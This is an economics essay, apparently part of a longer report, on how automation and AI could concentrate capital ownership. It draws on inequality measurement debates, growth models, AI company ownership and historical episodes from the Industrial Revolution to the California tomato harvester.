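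Auten, of the U.S. Treasury, and Splinter, of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, dispute this. In *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024), they estimate that the top 1 percent received about 14 percent of pre-tax income in 2019, compared with 19 or 20 percent under the other team's method. They find that, after taxes and transfers, the top 1 percent's share has changed little since the 1960s and incomes have risen in every group.

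Both teams start from the same tax returns, and much of the gap between their estimates comes from how they assign the large amount of business income that people don't report. Piketty, Saez and Zucman mostly assign it in proportion to reported business income, which puts much of it at the top. Auten and Splinter use the results of tax audits, which place more of it lower down the income distribution. Piketty, Saez and Zucman reply that this makes unreported business income implausibly equal compared with reported business income. Ordinary audits are also known to miss the more sophisticated schemes of the rich. Auten and Splinter also adjust for falling marriage rates, which change how many tax returns make up the top 1 percent, and for a 1986 tax reform that led many owners to move business income onto their personal returns, where it looked like new income.

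Unreported income is hard to assign to income groups, so the dispute may never be settled. Both sides find that the top share of income before taxes rose and that taxes and transfers raised incomes at the bottom, but they disagree about the size of both effects. On either account, the bottom half's gains depended heavily on the government, so growth in mean income is a poor guide to what people without much capital earn in the market.

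### Why ownership may keep concentrating

A fortune grows each year by its return times the share of that return its owner reinvests. If one investor earns 7 percent, another earns 5 percent, and both reinvest everything, their fortunes grow at 7 and 5 percent. If both earn 10 percent but one reinvests 70 percent of the return and the other reinvests 50 percent, their fortunes also grow at 7 and 5 percent.

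If the top 1 percent started with 32 percent of all wealth and their fortunes grew at 7 percent a year while everyone else's grew at 5 percent, their share would reach 45 percent after 30 years, 55 percent after 50 and 76 percent after a century. Their actual share rose from about 23 percent in 1989 to 32.5 percent in 2026, which corresponds to a gap in growth rates of about 1.3 percentage points a year. If that gap continued, the top 1 percent would own half of all American wealth in the early 2080s.

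Wages have slowed the concentration of capital. People who start with nothing can save from their pay, and Trammell and Patel argue that more capital has tended to raise wages and lower returns. They expect full automation to end both effects. Even if everyone then faced the same taxes, saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they think the income Gini might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Differences in saving and returns would push it higher than 0.95.

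**Saving.** Rich people have historically saved more of their income than poor people. Trammell and Patel's argument doesn't depend on why, because when nearly all income comes from investments, people who persistently save more end up among the richest.

The best evidence on returns to wealth comes from Scandinavia, where governments have recorded what each household owns. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) uses twelve years of Norwegian tax records covering the whole population. The yearly return was 18 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of wealth than at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because people with little wealth often have large debts, and the interest is large relative to their net worth. But returns also differed within narrow types of asset. The same people tended to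 earn high returns year after year, and their children tended to earn high returns too.

Using Swedish records, Bach, Calvet and Sodini found in *Rich Pickings?* (2020) that expected returns rise with wealth mainly because richer households take more of the risk that comes with owning stocks and businesses. If so, a small saver can get most of the same return from an index fund. But an index fund won't close the gap if the rich earn more because of better information or access to better deals, as some of the Norwegian results suggest.

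Small investors are finding it harder to buy into part of American corporate capital because more of it is in private firms. According to Trammell and Patel, firms that don't trade on a stock exchange held 8 percent of this capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. They link the rise to the growing importance of intangible assets such as software and secret technology. Outsiders find these assets hard to value, and publishing the details would make them less valuable, so small investors will pay less for the shares than large investors who can send in their own experts. Much of each year's growth comes from young firms that expand very quickly while they are still private, so the public misses it.

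They add that extreme inequality would weaken the reason to go public. A company lists its shares to reach more investors, and if a few people owned nearly everything, it would gain little from reaching the rest. On the other hand, AI might make companies easier to value, or make it cheaper to pool small savings. The 19 percent also includes ordinary family companies, so it doesn't measure how much AI the public can't buy.

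**Inheritance.** Today people mostly build wealth by saving from their wages, then spend it in retirement. Without wages, a child's wealth would depend on what the parents own and how much of it they pass on. Longer lives would delay inheritance. The Fed's 2025 survey found that families headed by someone aged 75 or older were America's wealthiest, while the youngest families had lost wealth over the previous three years (ABC News, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*, 2026).

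New founders have regularly displaced old fortunes, and heirs have regularly spent them. Trammell and Patel expect founders to stop displacing old fortunes once machines do the work of entrepreneurs, because the gains would go to the machines' owners. They also expect spending by heirs to erode fortunes less as families use trusts that forbid heirs to spend the money quickly. A family that squandered its capital could never earn it back.

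### How automation raises the return on wealth

All these forces would operate without any new technology, but Moll, Rachel and Restrepo argue in *Uneven Growth* (2022) that automation strengthens them by raising the return on wealth.

In many growth models, a higher return on capital can't last, because extra saving pushes it back down to the level that just compensates savers for delaying consumption. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo instead assume that each year some households lose their wealth, for example through death, and start again with only a wage. Because some households are always rebuilding their savings from zero, the return has to be permanently higher when the economy needs more capital.

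A stripped-down version with a single wage shows how. The income of a household that keeps its fortune grows at a rate g, and a fraction p of fortunes disappears each year. Losing a fortune takes away the household's capital income and leaves the wage, so the yearly loss is p times all capital income. In a steady state, growth and losses balance:

> g × total income = p × capital income, so g = p × capital share

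A household's spending, and with it its income, grows faster when the return r is further above its rate of impatience, ρ. With γ for how much people dislike uneven spending over time, g = (r − ρ) ÷ γ, which gives the return:

> r = ρ + γ × p × capital share

The capital share here is after depreciation. Automation raises this share, which raises the return on capital and keeps it higher. Fortunes that survive then grow faster, so the top of the distribution becomes more unequal. In this version, the top 1 percent's share of income is 0.01 raised to the power of the labor share. The table uses an impatience rate of 2 percent, a γ of 2 and a 4 percent chance each year of losing a fortune.

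| Capital share | Return on wealth | Top 1%'s share of income | Median income ÷ mean income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 3% | 89% |
| 50% | 6% | 10% | 71% |
| 75% | 8% | 32% | 42% |
| 95% | 9.6% | 79% | 10% |

The first row greatly understates the top 1 percent's income because the calculation uses the same wage and the same return for everyone. The change from row to row is more informative. At a capital share of 95 percent, as in the hundred-person economy after automation, the median household's income would be a tenth of the mean.

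The full model has many kinds of workers, whom automation affects differently. When Moll, Rachel and Restrepo applied it to American automation since 1980, it produced stagnant wages at the bottom and part of the observed rise in income and wealth inequality. Interest rates fell for most of that period, which seems to count against the model, but they argue that the relevant return is the one on productive businesses, which rose relative to the return on safe assets such as government bonds. Market power could also have raised the return on business, as the dispute over the falling labor share showed, so we can't conclude from the data that automation was the cause.

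*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* models 2,000 households that earn different returns, and a household that does well one year tends to do well the next. In this economy, which has no taxes or government, wealth concentration depends largely on how much returns differ between households. With a typical spread (standard deviation) of 3 percentage points, the top 1 percent end up with about 12 percent of wealth. They have 24 percent with a spread of 5 points and 39 percent with 7. The 5-point spread follows the Norwegian research, but it gives the top tenth only 53 percent of wealth, compared with 68 percent in the American accounts. The simulation seems to understate American concentration or to leave out something that produces it.

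A third model, by Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, asks what happens to spending when households don't own all the gains from automation. Firms that replace workers earn an extra profit, or rent. Households receive some fraction of it in proportion to their savings, and the rest leaves the household sector, for example to foreign owners:

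> return to savers = return on capital + fraction owned by households × automation rents ÷ capital

In Bayraktar's adverse scenario, low-skilled workers lose many tasks, AI makes old equipment obsolete and few households own the rents. Consumption and capital end up lower than they would without automation. With larger productivity gains, less obsolescence and broader ownership, both end up higher. A rough check against American data puts the current economy near the boundary between these outcomes. Bayraktar describes the adverse scenario as a stress test. The scenarios change several things at once, so they don't isolate the effect of ownership.

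### Who owns the AI companies

Many of the companies spending most on AI, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, have traded on stock exchanges for years, so anyone with an index fund owns a little of each. But the developers of the best-known models grew as private companies.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Under the restructuring it announced in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 percent of a new for-profit company. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. Later investment rounds dilute such stakes. At the time of the restructuring, OpenAI was valued at $500 billion, which made Microsoft's stake worth about $135 billion. Microsoft was worth about $4 trillion, so someone with $10,000 of Microsoft shares indirectly owned about $340 of OpenAI.

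Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Until then its owners were its seven founders, its employees and private investors. The largest outside holders had been Amazon, which had invested $8 billion by the end of 2024, and Google, which owned 14 percent in early 2025 according to court filings. The company's valuation nearly tripled from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion that September, and the public could share in that gain only through companies such as Amazon and Google. This fits Trammell and Patel's account of growth that happens before a company lists.

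But their example is now partly out of date. They wrote in December 2025 that an American couldn't buy Musk's company xAI through a retirement account, though the sultan of Oman could invest in it. SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026 and began trading in June, which let small investors buy in. The listing also made Musk the world's first trillionaire, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026). New shareholders don't necessarily gain much say over a company, since votes and profits can go to different people.

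Some of these owners have promised to give away most of their money. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012, and Altman, who said he held no direct stake in OpenAI, signed it in 2024. The pledge is a public promise by very rich people to give away more than half of their fortunes, and it is not legally binding.

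Donations on this scale would change who benefits from AI profits, but perhaps not how many people decide where the profits go. A founder with 1 percent of a trillion-dollar company who gives away 80 percent keeps $2 billion and sends $8 billion to causes of their choice. If the money goes to a foundation, it may also keep growing. American foundations must spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year, but Trammell and Patel point out that this rule would barely limit their growth if returns rose far above 5 percent. At a return of 20 percent, a foundation that pays out 5 percent would still grow by 14 percent a year, and might increase its share of the economy.

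### Ownership across countries

Most people live in countries that own very little of this capital. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the richest tenth of the world's adults own 76 percent of all wealth and the poorest half own 2 percent.

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. Their main advantage was workers who lacked equipment, so importing machines and methods raised output quickly. Trammell and Patel, following Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), argue that this advantage disappears when machines can replace workers.

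Suppose one country has ten times as much capital per person as another, and both use the same technology. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1 and the capital share is one third, the richer country's income per person is only 2.2 times as high. Each new machine adds far more output in the poorer country, so investors have a reason to build there. Under full automation, output is proportional to capital, so the richer country's income per person is ten times as high. A new machine then adds the same output in both countries, and investors have no reason to favor the poorer one. The income ratio stays at ten unless the poorer country saves a larger share of its income.

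Natural resources might help some countries. American firms, for example, are building data centers in the Gulf states for their energy, not their workers. But natural resources earn only a small share of world income. Even if poor countries owned all of them, that share would have to rise a lot to close the gap with rich countries. Poor countries don't even own all the resources within their borders. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's, for example.

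Ownership of a country's capital can also shift abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* models a country, such as Britain, that uses a foreign company's AI. The company charges more than its costs and takes the difference out of the country as a licence fee worth about an eighth of national output. Foreign owners save much of that income and buy shares in the country's other businesses with it. In the long run they own about 70 percent of the country's capital, or nearly all of it if the fee grows as AI does more of the work.

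The fee is an assumption. The leading AI companies have mostly run at a loss, and competition could push prices down toward costs, which would make the transfer much smaller. But the mechanism works as long as the same foreign owners collect a profit every year and reinvest it, even if AI isn't unusually expensive. If the AI company is American, the fee stays in the United States, where about half of directly held stock belongs to 1 percent of households.

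## Who gained when work was mechanized in the past?

When Britain became the first country to mechanize, most of its workers owned no capital. Household budgets from the Industrial Revolution suggest that working families on average saved nothing, so landlords and employers did nearly all the saving and owned nearly all the capital it financed. Workers could gain from the new machines only through higher wages or lower prices. Economic historians agree that real wages rose little for decades, but disagree about how many decades and who gained in the meantime.

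### Engels' pause

Between 1780 and 1840, output per British worker rose by 46 percent while real wages (wages adjusted for price changes) rose by only 12 percent, according to *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009). The title refers to Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book on the English working class accused industrialists of growing rich on workers' misery. From 1840 to 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 percent compared with 90 percent.

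Allen estimates that labor's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about 50 percent in the mid-nineteenth, then climbed back by 1900. The yearly return on capital, before depreciation, rose from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent.

In Allen's model, better technology has the same effect as adding workers, because each worker can do more. The extra "effective" workers needed equipment, and the people industry drew into towns needed houses and streets. Capital could hardly replace labor in most industries, and Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between them at about 0.2. Capital therefore became the scarce input, and its owners received a larger share of income.

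The owners invested part of this gain. Allen estimates that capitalists saved about 20 percent of profits and landlords about 14 percent of rents. At those rates, the shift of income toward profits would by itself have raised investment from 7.6 percent of national income in 1800 to 9.3 percent in 1840. By mid-century Britain had built enough capital to match its technology, and wages began to rise along with output.

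When Allen reruns the model without population growth, wages nearly keep pace with output, because the country has fewer new workers to equip. But population growth can't be the whole cause, since it was just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising quickly.

Allen concludes that wages could not have kept up with productivity in the early decades, because income had to move to property owners before they could finance the investment. That follows only if no one else saves. If workers had owned shares in the mills, or if Parliament had taxed profits and invested the money, Britain might have built the same capital with different owners.

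### Did employers gain at workers' expense?

Allen's wage figure comes from the historian Charles Feinstein, who divided manual workers' average earnings by a cost-of-living index. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, built a different price index and found a much larger rise in wages. Clark also thinks the economy grew more slowly than most historians believe and concludes that workers were the main winners of the Industrial Revolution.

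Allen replies that Clark's estimate of growth relies on rents from newly signed leases. During the inflation of the Napoleonic Wars, these rents rose above the average rent, which makes Britain look too rich in 1801 and its later growth look too slow. Allen adds that even Clark's wage series shows a pause.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, sees no good reason to prefer Clark's wage data but still rejects Allen's account. Redoing the calculation with Allen's own methods and price index, Crafts gets growth of 39 percent in output per worker and 18 percent in real wages. He then uses newer estimates of GDP to work out labor's share of income:

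| Estimate | Real wages, 1780–1840 | Labor share in 1800 | Labor share in 1840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | up 12% | 55.8% | 49.0% |
| Crafts | up 18% | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| Clark, as Crafts reports him | up 46.5% | 57.7% | 64.5% |

Wages could lag behind output while labor's share rose because workers did not buy what they made. Suppose a town makes cloth and eats bread. If each worker makes twice as much cloth, but a piece of cloth buys half as much bread, the workers can keep the same share of the town's income and still buy no more bread than before.

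British factories made cotton cloth cheaper and exported much of it, so part of the gain from mechanization went to customers abroad. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of British exports fell by 44 percent relative to imports. Crafts finds that output per worker rose 43.9 percent between 1770 and 1840. Wages rose 39.8 percent measured against the prices of what Britain produced, but only 27.1 percent measured against the prices of what workers bought.

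Profits rose from 17 percent of income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, while land rents fell from 22 percent to 8.5. On Crafts's figures, then, capital owners' gains came mainly from landowners' share. Allen's later work supports Crafts. Using tables from the period that listed how many families belonged to each class and what they earned, Allen put labor's share at 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846. That finding also weakens the explanation based on profits and investment, because Allen had inferred the low elasticity from a fall in labor's share.

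Crafts thinks wages grew slowly mainly because the economy did. The famous inventions changed only a few industries at first. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed about 13 percent of workers even in 1851, and steam power added about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Britain's population was also growing three times as fast as it had before 1770, which in earlier times would have pushed wages down.

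The Industrial Revolution is weak evidence that machines shift income from workers to owners across a whole economy. Even by Allen's larger estimate, labor's share of income fell by about seven percentage points between 1800 and 1840, far less than some models of full automation imply. The period is better evidence that workers' living standards can trail output for two generations.

### The handloom weavers

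National averages hide what happened to the people whose work the machines took over. Cotton spinning was mechanized first. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work, and by about 1795 it took 300, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Many spinners lost their work, but cheap yarn greatly increased the demand for weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, and families could do it at home on a handloom. Weavers prospered in the 1780s and 1790s.

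The power loom, a weaving machine for factories, then spread through Britain, from about 2,400 looms in 1813 to 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. In 1806 a handloom weaver earned about 240 pence a week, twice the pay of a cotton factory worker. By 1820 the weaver earned 99 pence and the factory worker still about 120. One parliamentary inquiry found that a weaver's weekly earnings bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and only 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

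Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for the fall in handloom weavers' pay, but the timing complicates this. By the mid-1820s a power loom could do the work of about seven and a half handlooms. Even at that rate, all the power looms of 1820 would have replaced only about 106,000 handlooms, and Britain had 240,000 handloom weavers that year. Their number had more than doubled since 1788 and had not yet begun to fall. Overcrowding in a trade that anyone could enter probably explains much of the early drop in pay, and the power loom then removed any chance of recovery. Crafts puts weavers' weekly pay at 75 pence in 1830. By 1850 only 43,000 weavers were left.

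Few weavers could find better work. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, often women and children, whom employers could pay less and control more easily. Spinning was already mechanized, and no other industry was growing quickly. Some weavers also refused to enter the factories. The historian E. P. Thompson, whose work Acemoglu and Johnson draw on, wrote that weavers had controlled their own hours and worked alongside their families, and that they saw mill work as a loss of status.

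Mechanization also changed who owned the equipment. Many handloom weavers had resembled small businesses, selling cloth rather than labor. In 1780, cotton spinners complained to a parliamentary committee that the small machines people used at home belonged to the poor, while the patented factory machines were "generally in the Hands of the Rich". Families that owned a spinning jenny or a handloom owned capital, but later machines made it nearly worthless.

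### Why Ricardo changed his mind

In 1819 David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told his fellow members of Parliament that machines did not reduce employers' need for workers. Two years later, in a new chapter called "On Machinery" in the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he wrote that he had changed his mind.

In the chapter's example, a capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays workers. Each year the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000. That replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000, which the capitalist spends.

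One year the capitalist sets half the workers to building a machine. By the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of necessities. After spending his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left to pay workers the next year, down from £13,000. His wealth is still £20,000, and he needs only the usual £2,000 profit to be as well off as before. More than half the workers lose their jobs.

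The owner in this example has no reason to avoid the machine, because his income depends on profit, while the workers' income depends on what he spends on wages. Some historians think Ricardo expected the harm to pass, since higher productivity would eventually lead to more saving and more demand for labor. Allen's model has a similar mechanism. But Ricardo wrote in a letter of June 1821 that if machines could do all the work, nobody would demand labor.

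Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' collapse changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. He entered Parliament in 1819 and served on a committee on poor relief when weavers' petitions and protests were prominent. That August, troops attacked a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people demanding political reform in Manchester, an event known as the Peterloo Massacre. Ricardo had already read and rejected the economist John Barton's argument that machinery could reduce the demand for labor, so events may have persuaded him where Barton had not. The link is plausible, but no one has found a document in which Ricardo makes it. In his example, money moves from wages into machines, whereas the weavers were undersold by power looms.

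### Who owned the land

Land was the most important capital in farming. English villagers had long farmed scattered strips in open fields and shared common land, where many people could graze animals without owning the ground. Enclosure replaced these arrangements with consolidated private holdings.

According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality*, from around 1700 Parliament let the owners of three-quarters of an area's land, by value, petition to enclose all of it. A few large landowners could therefore overrule the many small ones in a village, and people who used the commons but owned no land had no say.

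*The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) uses a data set of 15,000 parishes to compare those enclosed by acts of Parliament between 1750 and 1830 with those that were not. Enclosed parishes had higher yields and more unequal landholding. Owners may have enclosed the most promising land first, which would distort the comparison, so the study also uses a feature of the parliamentary process to isolate the effect of enclosure. Summerhill, in *Comment on Heldring, Robinson, and Vollmer*, describes it as the first causal assessment of enclosure's effects. Earlier writers had argued from a pair of parishes or a single region.

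The three economists explain in an article for the Cato Institute, a think tank, why enclosure hurt small owners. Some common rights were much easier to prove than others, and not every right brought compensation. Enclosure was also expensive, so people who could not borrow might have had to sell. Earlier research on Northamptonshire found that the number of small landowners fell by 21 percent in parishes after enclosure but did not change in parishes that stayed open.

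Enclosure determined who would own the land when machines arrived, although it did not involve a new machine itself. Allen disputes the old claim that it drove workers off the land.

Threshing, which separates grain from the stalk, had given farm laborers paid work through the winter until threshing machines took much of it away. In 1830 laborers across the English countryside began burning barns and breaking the machines, in riots named after their mythical leader, Captain Swing.

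Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, collected new data on where farmers had adopted threshing machines and found more riots in places with more machines. To check that the machines were the cause, they used the share of heavy soil in each parish. Heavy soil suits wheat, the crop that early machines threshed best, so it predicts where farmers would buy machines, and riots could not have affected the soil.

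How much the machines hurt workers depended on what other means of support they had. Caprettini and Voth found less rioting where laborers could get other jobs, and a stronger effect of the machines on rioting where enclosure had already made workers poorer. A family that could keep a cow on the common still had something to live on when winter wages disappeared.

### The tomato harvester

California's tomato harvest was also mechanized in the 1960s. Early harvesting machines needed 2.9 hours of labor per ton of tomatoes, 60 percent less than picking by hand, according to Choices (2012), a magazine on farm economics. That implies a little over 7 hours per ton by hand. Manufacturers sold 75 machines in the state in 1964 and 250 in 1965. Within about five years, machines harvested 95 percent of the tomatoes California grew for canning and processing.

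Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, compared the gains from the tomato harvester with the cost of developing it, part of which the public had paid. They estimated a gross return to society of about 1,000 percent. The return was still very high after they subtracted displaced workers' lost wages, as if the workers had been fully compensated. Schmitz and Seckler explain that the tomato pickers were not organized, so they neither demanded compensation nor received any.

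The return shows that the winners gained enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Whether they would do so depended on bargaining power, which the pickers lacked. Compensation would also be possible in the hundred-person economy, where paying everyone enough to restore the propertyless worker's old income would take only 1 percent of the new output.

Some of the gain reached consumers, because tomatoes became cheaper. Charlton, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*, add that the total effect on farm jobs is unknown, since cheaper tomatoes also created work in processing plants. Among growers, large farms gained most because they could spread the price of a machine over more acres. Between 1964 and 1975, the number of California growers fell from 1,072 to 845, and the average grower's tomato acreage rose from 132 to 354. In 1979,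 critics sued the University of California for using public money on a machine that, in their view, put people out of work and helped only big producers.

### The mid-century exception

The United States in the decades after World War II is the best counterexample to a gloomy reading of this history. Mechanization was fast. Tractors finished replacing horses and mules on farms, and a mechanical cotton picker could do the work of at least 50 people. Factories automated too, which is why Meade worried about automation and property in 1964. Yet output per hour and the median family's real income both roughly doubled between the late 1940s and the early 1970s, and labor's share of business income stayed near its usual level of about 63 percent.

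Because labor's share of income held steady, a household with an average wage and no capital shared fully in this growth. Such a household was much less affected by who owned the tractors and assembly lines than the weavers had been by who owned the machines.

Southern cotton workers were also in a stronger position than the weavers, whose only alternative was factory work with lower status and little more pay. Northern factories offered them better pay, and many people had left the South for those jobs before the cotton picker became common. Farmers often hesitated to buy the machine because it was expensive and unfamiliar.

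### Why wages rose in the end

Acemoglu and Johnson attribute workers' gains to new tasks, which bring work back to people in the task model. After about 1850, railways and heavy industry needed people for design, repair, maintenance and record-keeping, and American methods of standardizing parts made unskilled workers more productive. This explanation also fits the mid-twentieth century, when growing industries hired people whom farms no longer needed.

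But new tasks were already appearing in Britain during the slow decades. Crafts cites figures showing that lower-middle-class families, many of whom did such work, rose from 8.6 percent of families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846. Either the new jobs were still too few to raise everyone's pay, or raising pay also required something else, such as the capital that Allen describes.

Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation is partly political, based on votes and trade unions. Fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote before 1832, and for much of the early Industrial Revolution the law forbade workers to bargain together, while factory owners could agree not to hire each other's workers. Both conditions later changed, but the dates don't fit a claim that politics started the recovery. Real wages were rising steadily by the late 1830s or the 1840s, but most urban working men did not get the vote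 until 1867, and unions gained secure legal status only in the 1870s. Politics may have kept wages rising and made factories safer, and it clearly ended the worst uses of child labor.

The spread of schooling fits the timing of workers' gains better in America than in Britain. Allen notes that literacy and school attendance in Britain increased little during the Industrial Revolution, and skilled workers' pay did not rise relative to that of the unskilled. In America, the share of young people who finished high school rose from about a tenth in 1910 to about half in 1940, just before the postwar boom. A more educated workforce could fill the new office and technical jobs.

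American unions were also near their peak in the 1950s, when they represented about a third of workers. They probably helped make pay more equal. They are a weaker explanation for the steady labor share, which held up for decades after union membership began to shrink. Taxes explain that share even less well, since economists measure it before tax. But the top federal income tax rate was 91 percent for most of the 1950s, which made it harder to turn a very high income into a lasting fortune.

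No single cause fits both countries, but in both, growing businesses needed more workers than they could easily find, and workers could use schooling, unions and votes to benefit from the shortage.

### When production no longer needs workers

All these recoveries happened while production still needed workers. Spinners could become weavers because machines could not yet weave. Mill profits eventually raised wages because new mills needed workers, a need reflected in Allen's low elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. If the new machines can also run themselves, reinvested profits will increase output without increasing demand for labor, and the catch-up after 1840 will be no guide to what happens to wages.

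The closest historical parallel may be farm horses and mules. American farms had about 24 million of them in 1910, and by 1960 tractors had replaced almost all. Farms became more productive, but no new task required horses in such numbers. The parallel is limited because people can learn other work, own tractors and vote.

Several of the forces that helped workers in the past would weaken if employers no longer needed their labor. A strike does little to a factory that runs without people, and schooling raises pay only if some employer wants the skill. A government could still tax the owners of machines and pay everyone else, as long as people without capital could get such a law passed.

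## Would cheap goods make ownership matter less?

Workers in the Industrial Revolution owned almost none of the new machines, but they could buy the cheaper cloth the machines made. Optimists about AI can similarly argue that if machines push the price of most goods close to zero, a household can live well without owning any robots, and it hardly matters who collects the profits. Musk's prediction that money will stop mattering is the extreme version of this argument.

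### What innovators kept in the past

This argument has historical support. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created for society in the second half of the twentieth century. Nearly all the rest went to buyers, mostly through lower prices. A later version of the study, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), adds estimates for major industries and reaches the same conclusion.

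Innovators keep so little because their advantage is small and short-lived. Nordhaus estimated that they capture about 7 percent of an invention's value at first, and that competition then erodes this profit by about 20 percent a year, while buyers keep the benefit for good. Suppose an invention is worth 100 a year to society forever, discounted at 9 percent a year. The benefit is worth about 1,111 today (100 ÷ 0.09). The innovator's profit starts at 7 a year and shrinks, so it is worth about 24 today (7 ÷ (0.09 + 0.20)), or 2.2 percent of the total.

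This figure counts only what economists call Schumpeterian profits, the extra return from having a new idea. It leaves out the ordinary return that people earned on the factories, trucks and buildings they owned, so capital's share of income could be large even though innovators' extra profit was tiny. And 2.2 percent of a very large gain is still a lot of money. In the hundred-person economy, robots add 90,000 a year to output, and 2.2 percent of that is almost a fifth of what the economy produced before.

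Low prices help a household only if its money income falls more slowly than prices do. Economists already adjust output and wages for prices, so in the hundred-person economy a wage of 50 buys 50 units' worth of goods at the new, lower prices. In Korinek and Suh's model, perfect competition keeps innovators from earning any extra profit, yet someone living on wages alone still ends up with 36 percent of the old wage.

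### What people gain from free AI

The adjusted figures do leave out the value of things people get for free. GDP largely excludes consumer surplus, the benefit buyers receive beyond what they pay.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated how much chatbots and similar tools are worth to their users. They asked about 2,000 American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a payment chosen at random between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value of a month's access.

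In March 2026 that average was $124.50 a month. Across 115 million users, this comes to a surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. AI companies' revenue from consumers was about $14 billion worldwide, so users received more than 90 percent of the combined surplus and revenue. Collis puts the share for 2024 at about 93 percent. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the surplus had reached $183 billion by July 2026, but only because more people were using the tools, as the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

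These results resemble Nordhaus's, but the mean is again much higher than the typical user's benefit. The median user would give up AI for about $11 a month, an eleventh of the mean. Twelve percent of users turned down even $500, and since the calculation values their access at $500, they account for about half of the mean. The median user's benefit, which usually comes free, is worth about $138 a year, or 0.16 percent of the median household's income, and would not replace a wage.

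The answers were also hypothetical, and some people might take the money if someone really offered it. But the $500 cap makes the estimate too low for the keenest users. The comparison with revenue leaves out what businesses pay for AI. That is a large omission, since about 11,900 large customers provided 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, according to Sacra, a research firm. A business that saves money with AI may cut its prices or keep the difference, and a survey of chatbot users doesn't show which.

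### One household's budget

Suppose a household spends 100 a month: 40 on things whose price AI later cuts by 90%, 30 on housing and 30 on everything else. After the price cut, the same purchases cost 4 + 30 + 30 = 64. If its income is still 100, the household can buy 100 ÷ 64 = 1.56 times as much as before. If rents also rise by half, the purchases cost 4 + 45 + 30 = 79, and it can buy 1.27 times as much.

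Both are real gains, but small next to a tenfold rise in average output. A household that started with the average income would end up with 16 percent of the average, or 13 percent if rents rose. Making AI's products free would add little, because the rest of the budget would still cost 60 and the household could buy at most 1.67 times as much as before. Rents would have to reach 2.2 times their old level to cancel the gain from cheaper goods.

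An optimist can fairly object that people change what they buy when some things become ten times cheaper. They would watch more films at home and go out less, for example. The table shows the household's gain as the multiple of its old income that it would have needed, at the old prices, to live equally well.

| How the household responds | AI's products at a tenth of the price | The same, and rents up by half |
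|---|---|---|
| Buys everything in the same proportions | 1.56 times | 1.27 times |
| Keeps spending 40 percent of its money on AI's products | 2.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Switches readily to AI's products (an elasticity of 2) | 4.6 times | 4.5 times |

In the last row, the household spends 87 percent of its money on AI's products, and the higher rent barely affects it. Its gain would approach tenfold only if those products could replace nearly everything else it buys, including housing. Families can't easily substitute software for a bedroom, so the first two rows are more realistic for people on ordinary incomes.

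Every row also holds the household's income at 100. In the first row, if income fell to 64, the household would be back where it started. A person who loses a job and has no other income gets nothing from low prices, except for goods that are free.

### What stays scarce

Robots could make houses cheap to build, but they can't make more land near a particular city center or beach. When supply is fixed, the price depends on what buyers can pay, and a few very rich buyers can push it beyond what other people can afford.

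The hundred-person economy shows how this could happen. Suppose the amount of land is fixed and everyone always spends the same fraction of their income on it. Before the robots, the ninety receive 58 percent of income, so they occupy 58 percent of the land by value. Afterwards both shares are 14 percent. Total spending on land has risen tenfold, so its price has too, but each of the ninety has only 2.4 times the income. They have more of everything else but can afford only about a quarter as much land as before.

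This probably overstates the effect on ordinary homes. Rich people tend to spend a smaller fraction of their income on housing, and they would rather compete for villas than for two-room flats. Cheap construction would also let developers build higher. But the owners might buy land as an investment. Any rise in rents would then go to whoever owns the land and buildings, so ownership would still matter even if goods were cheap.

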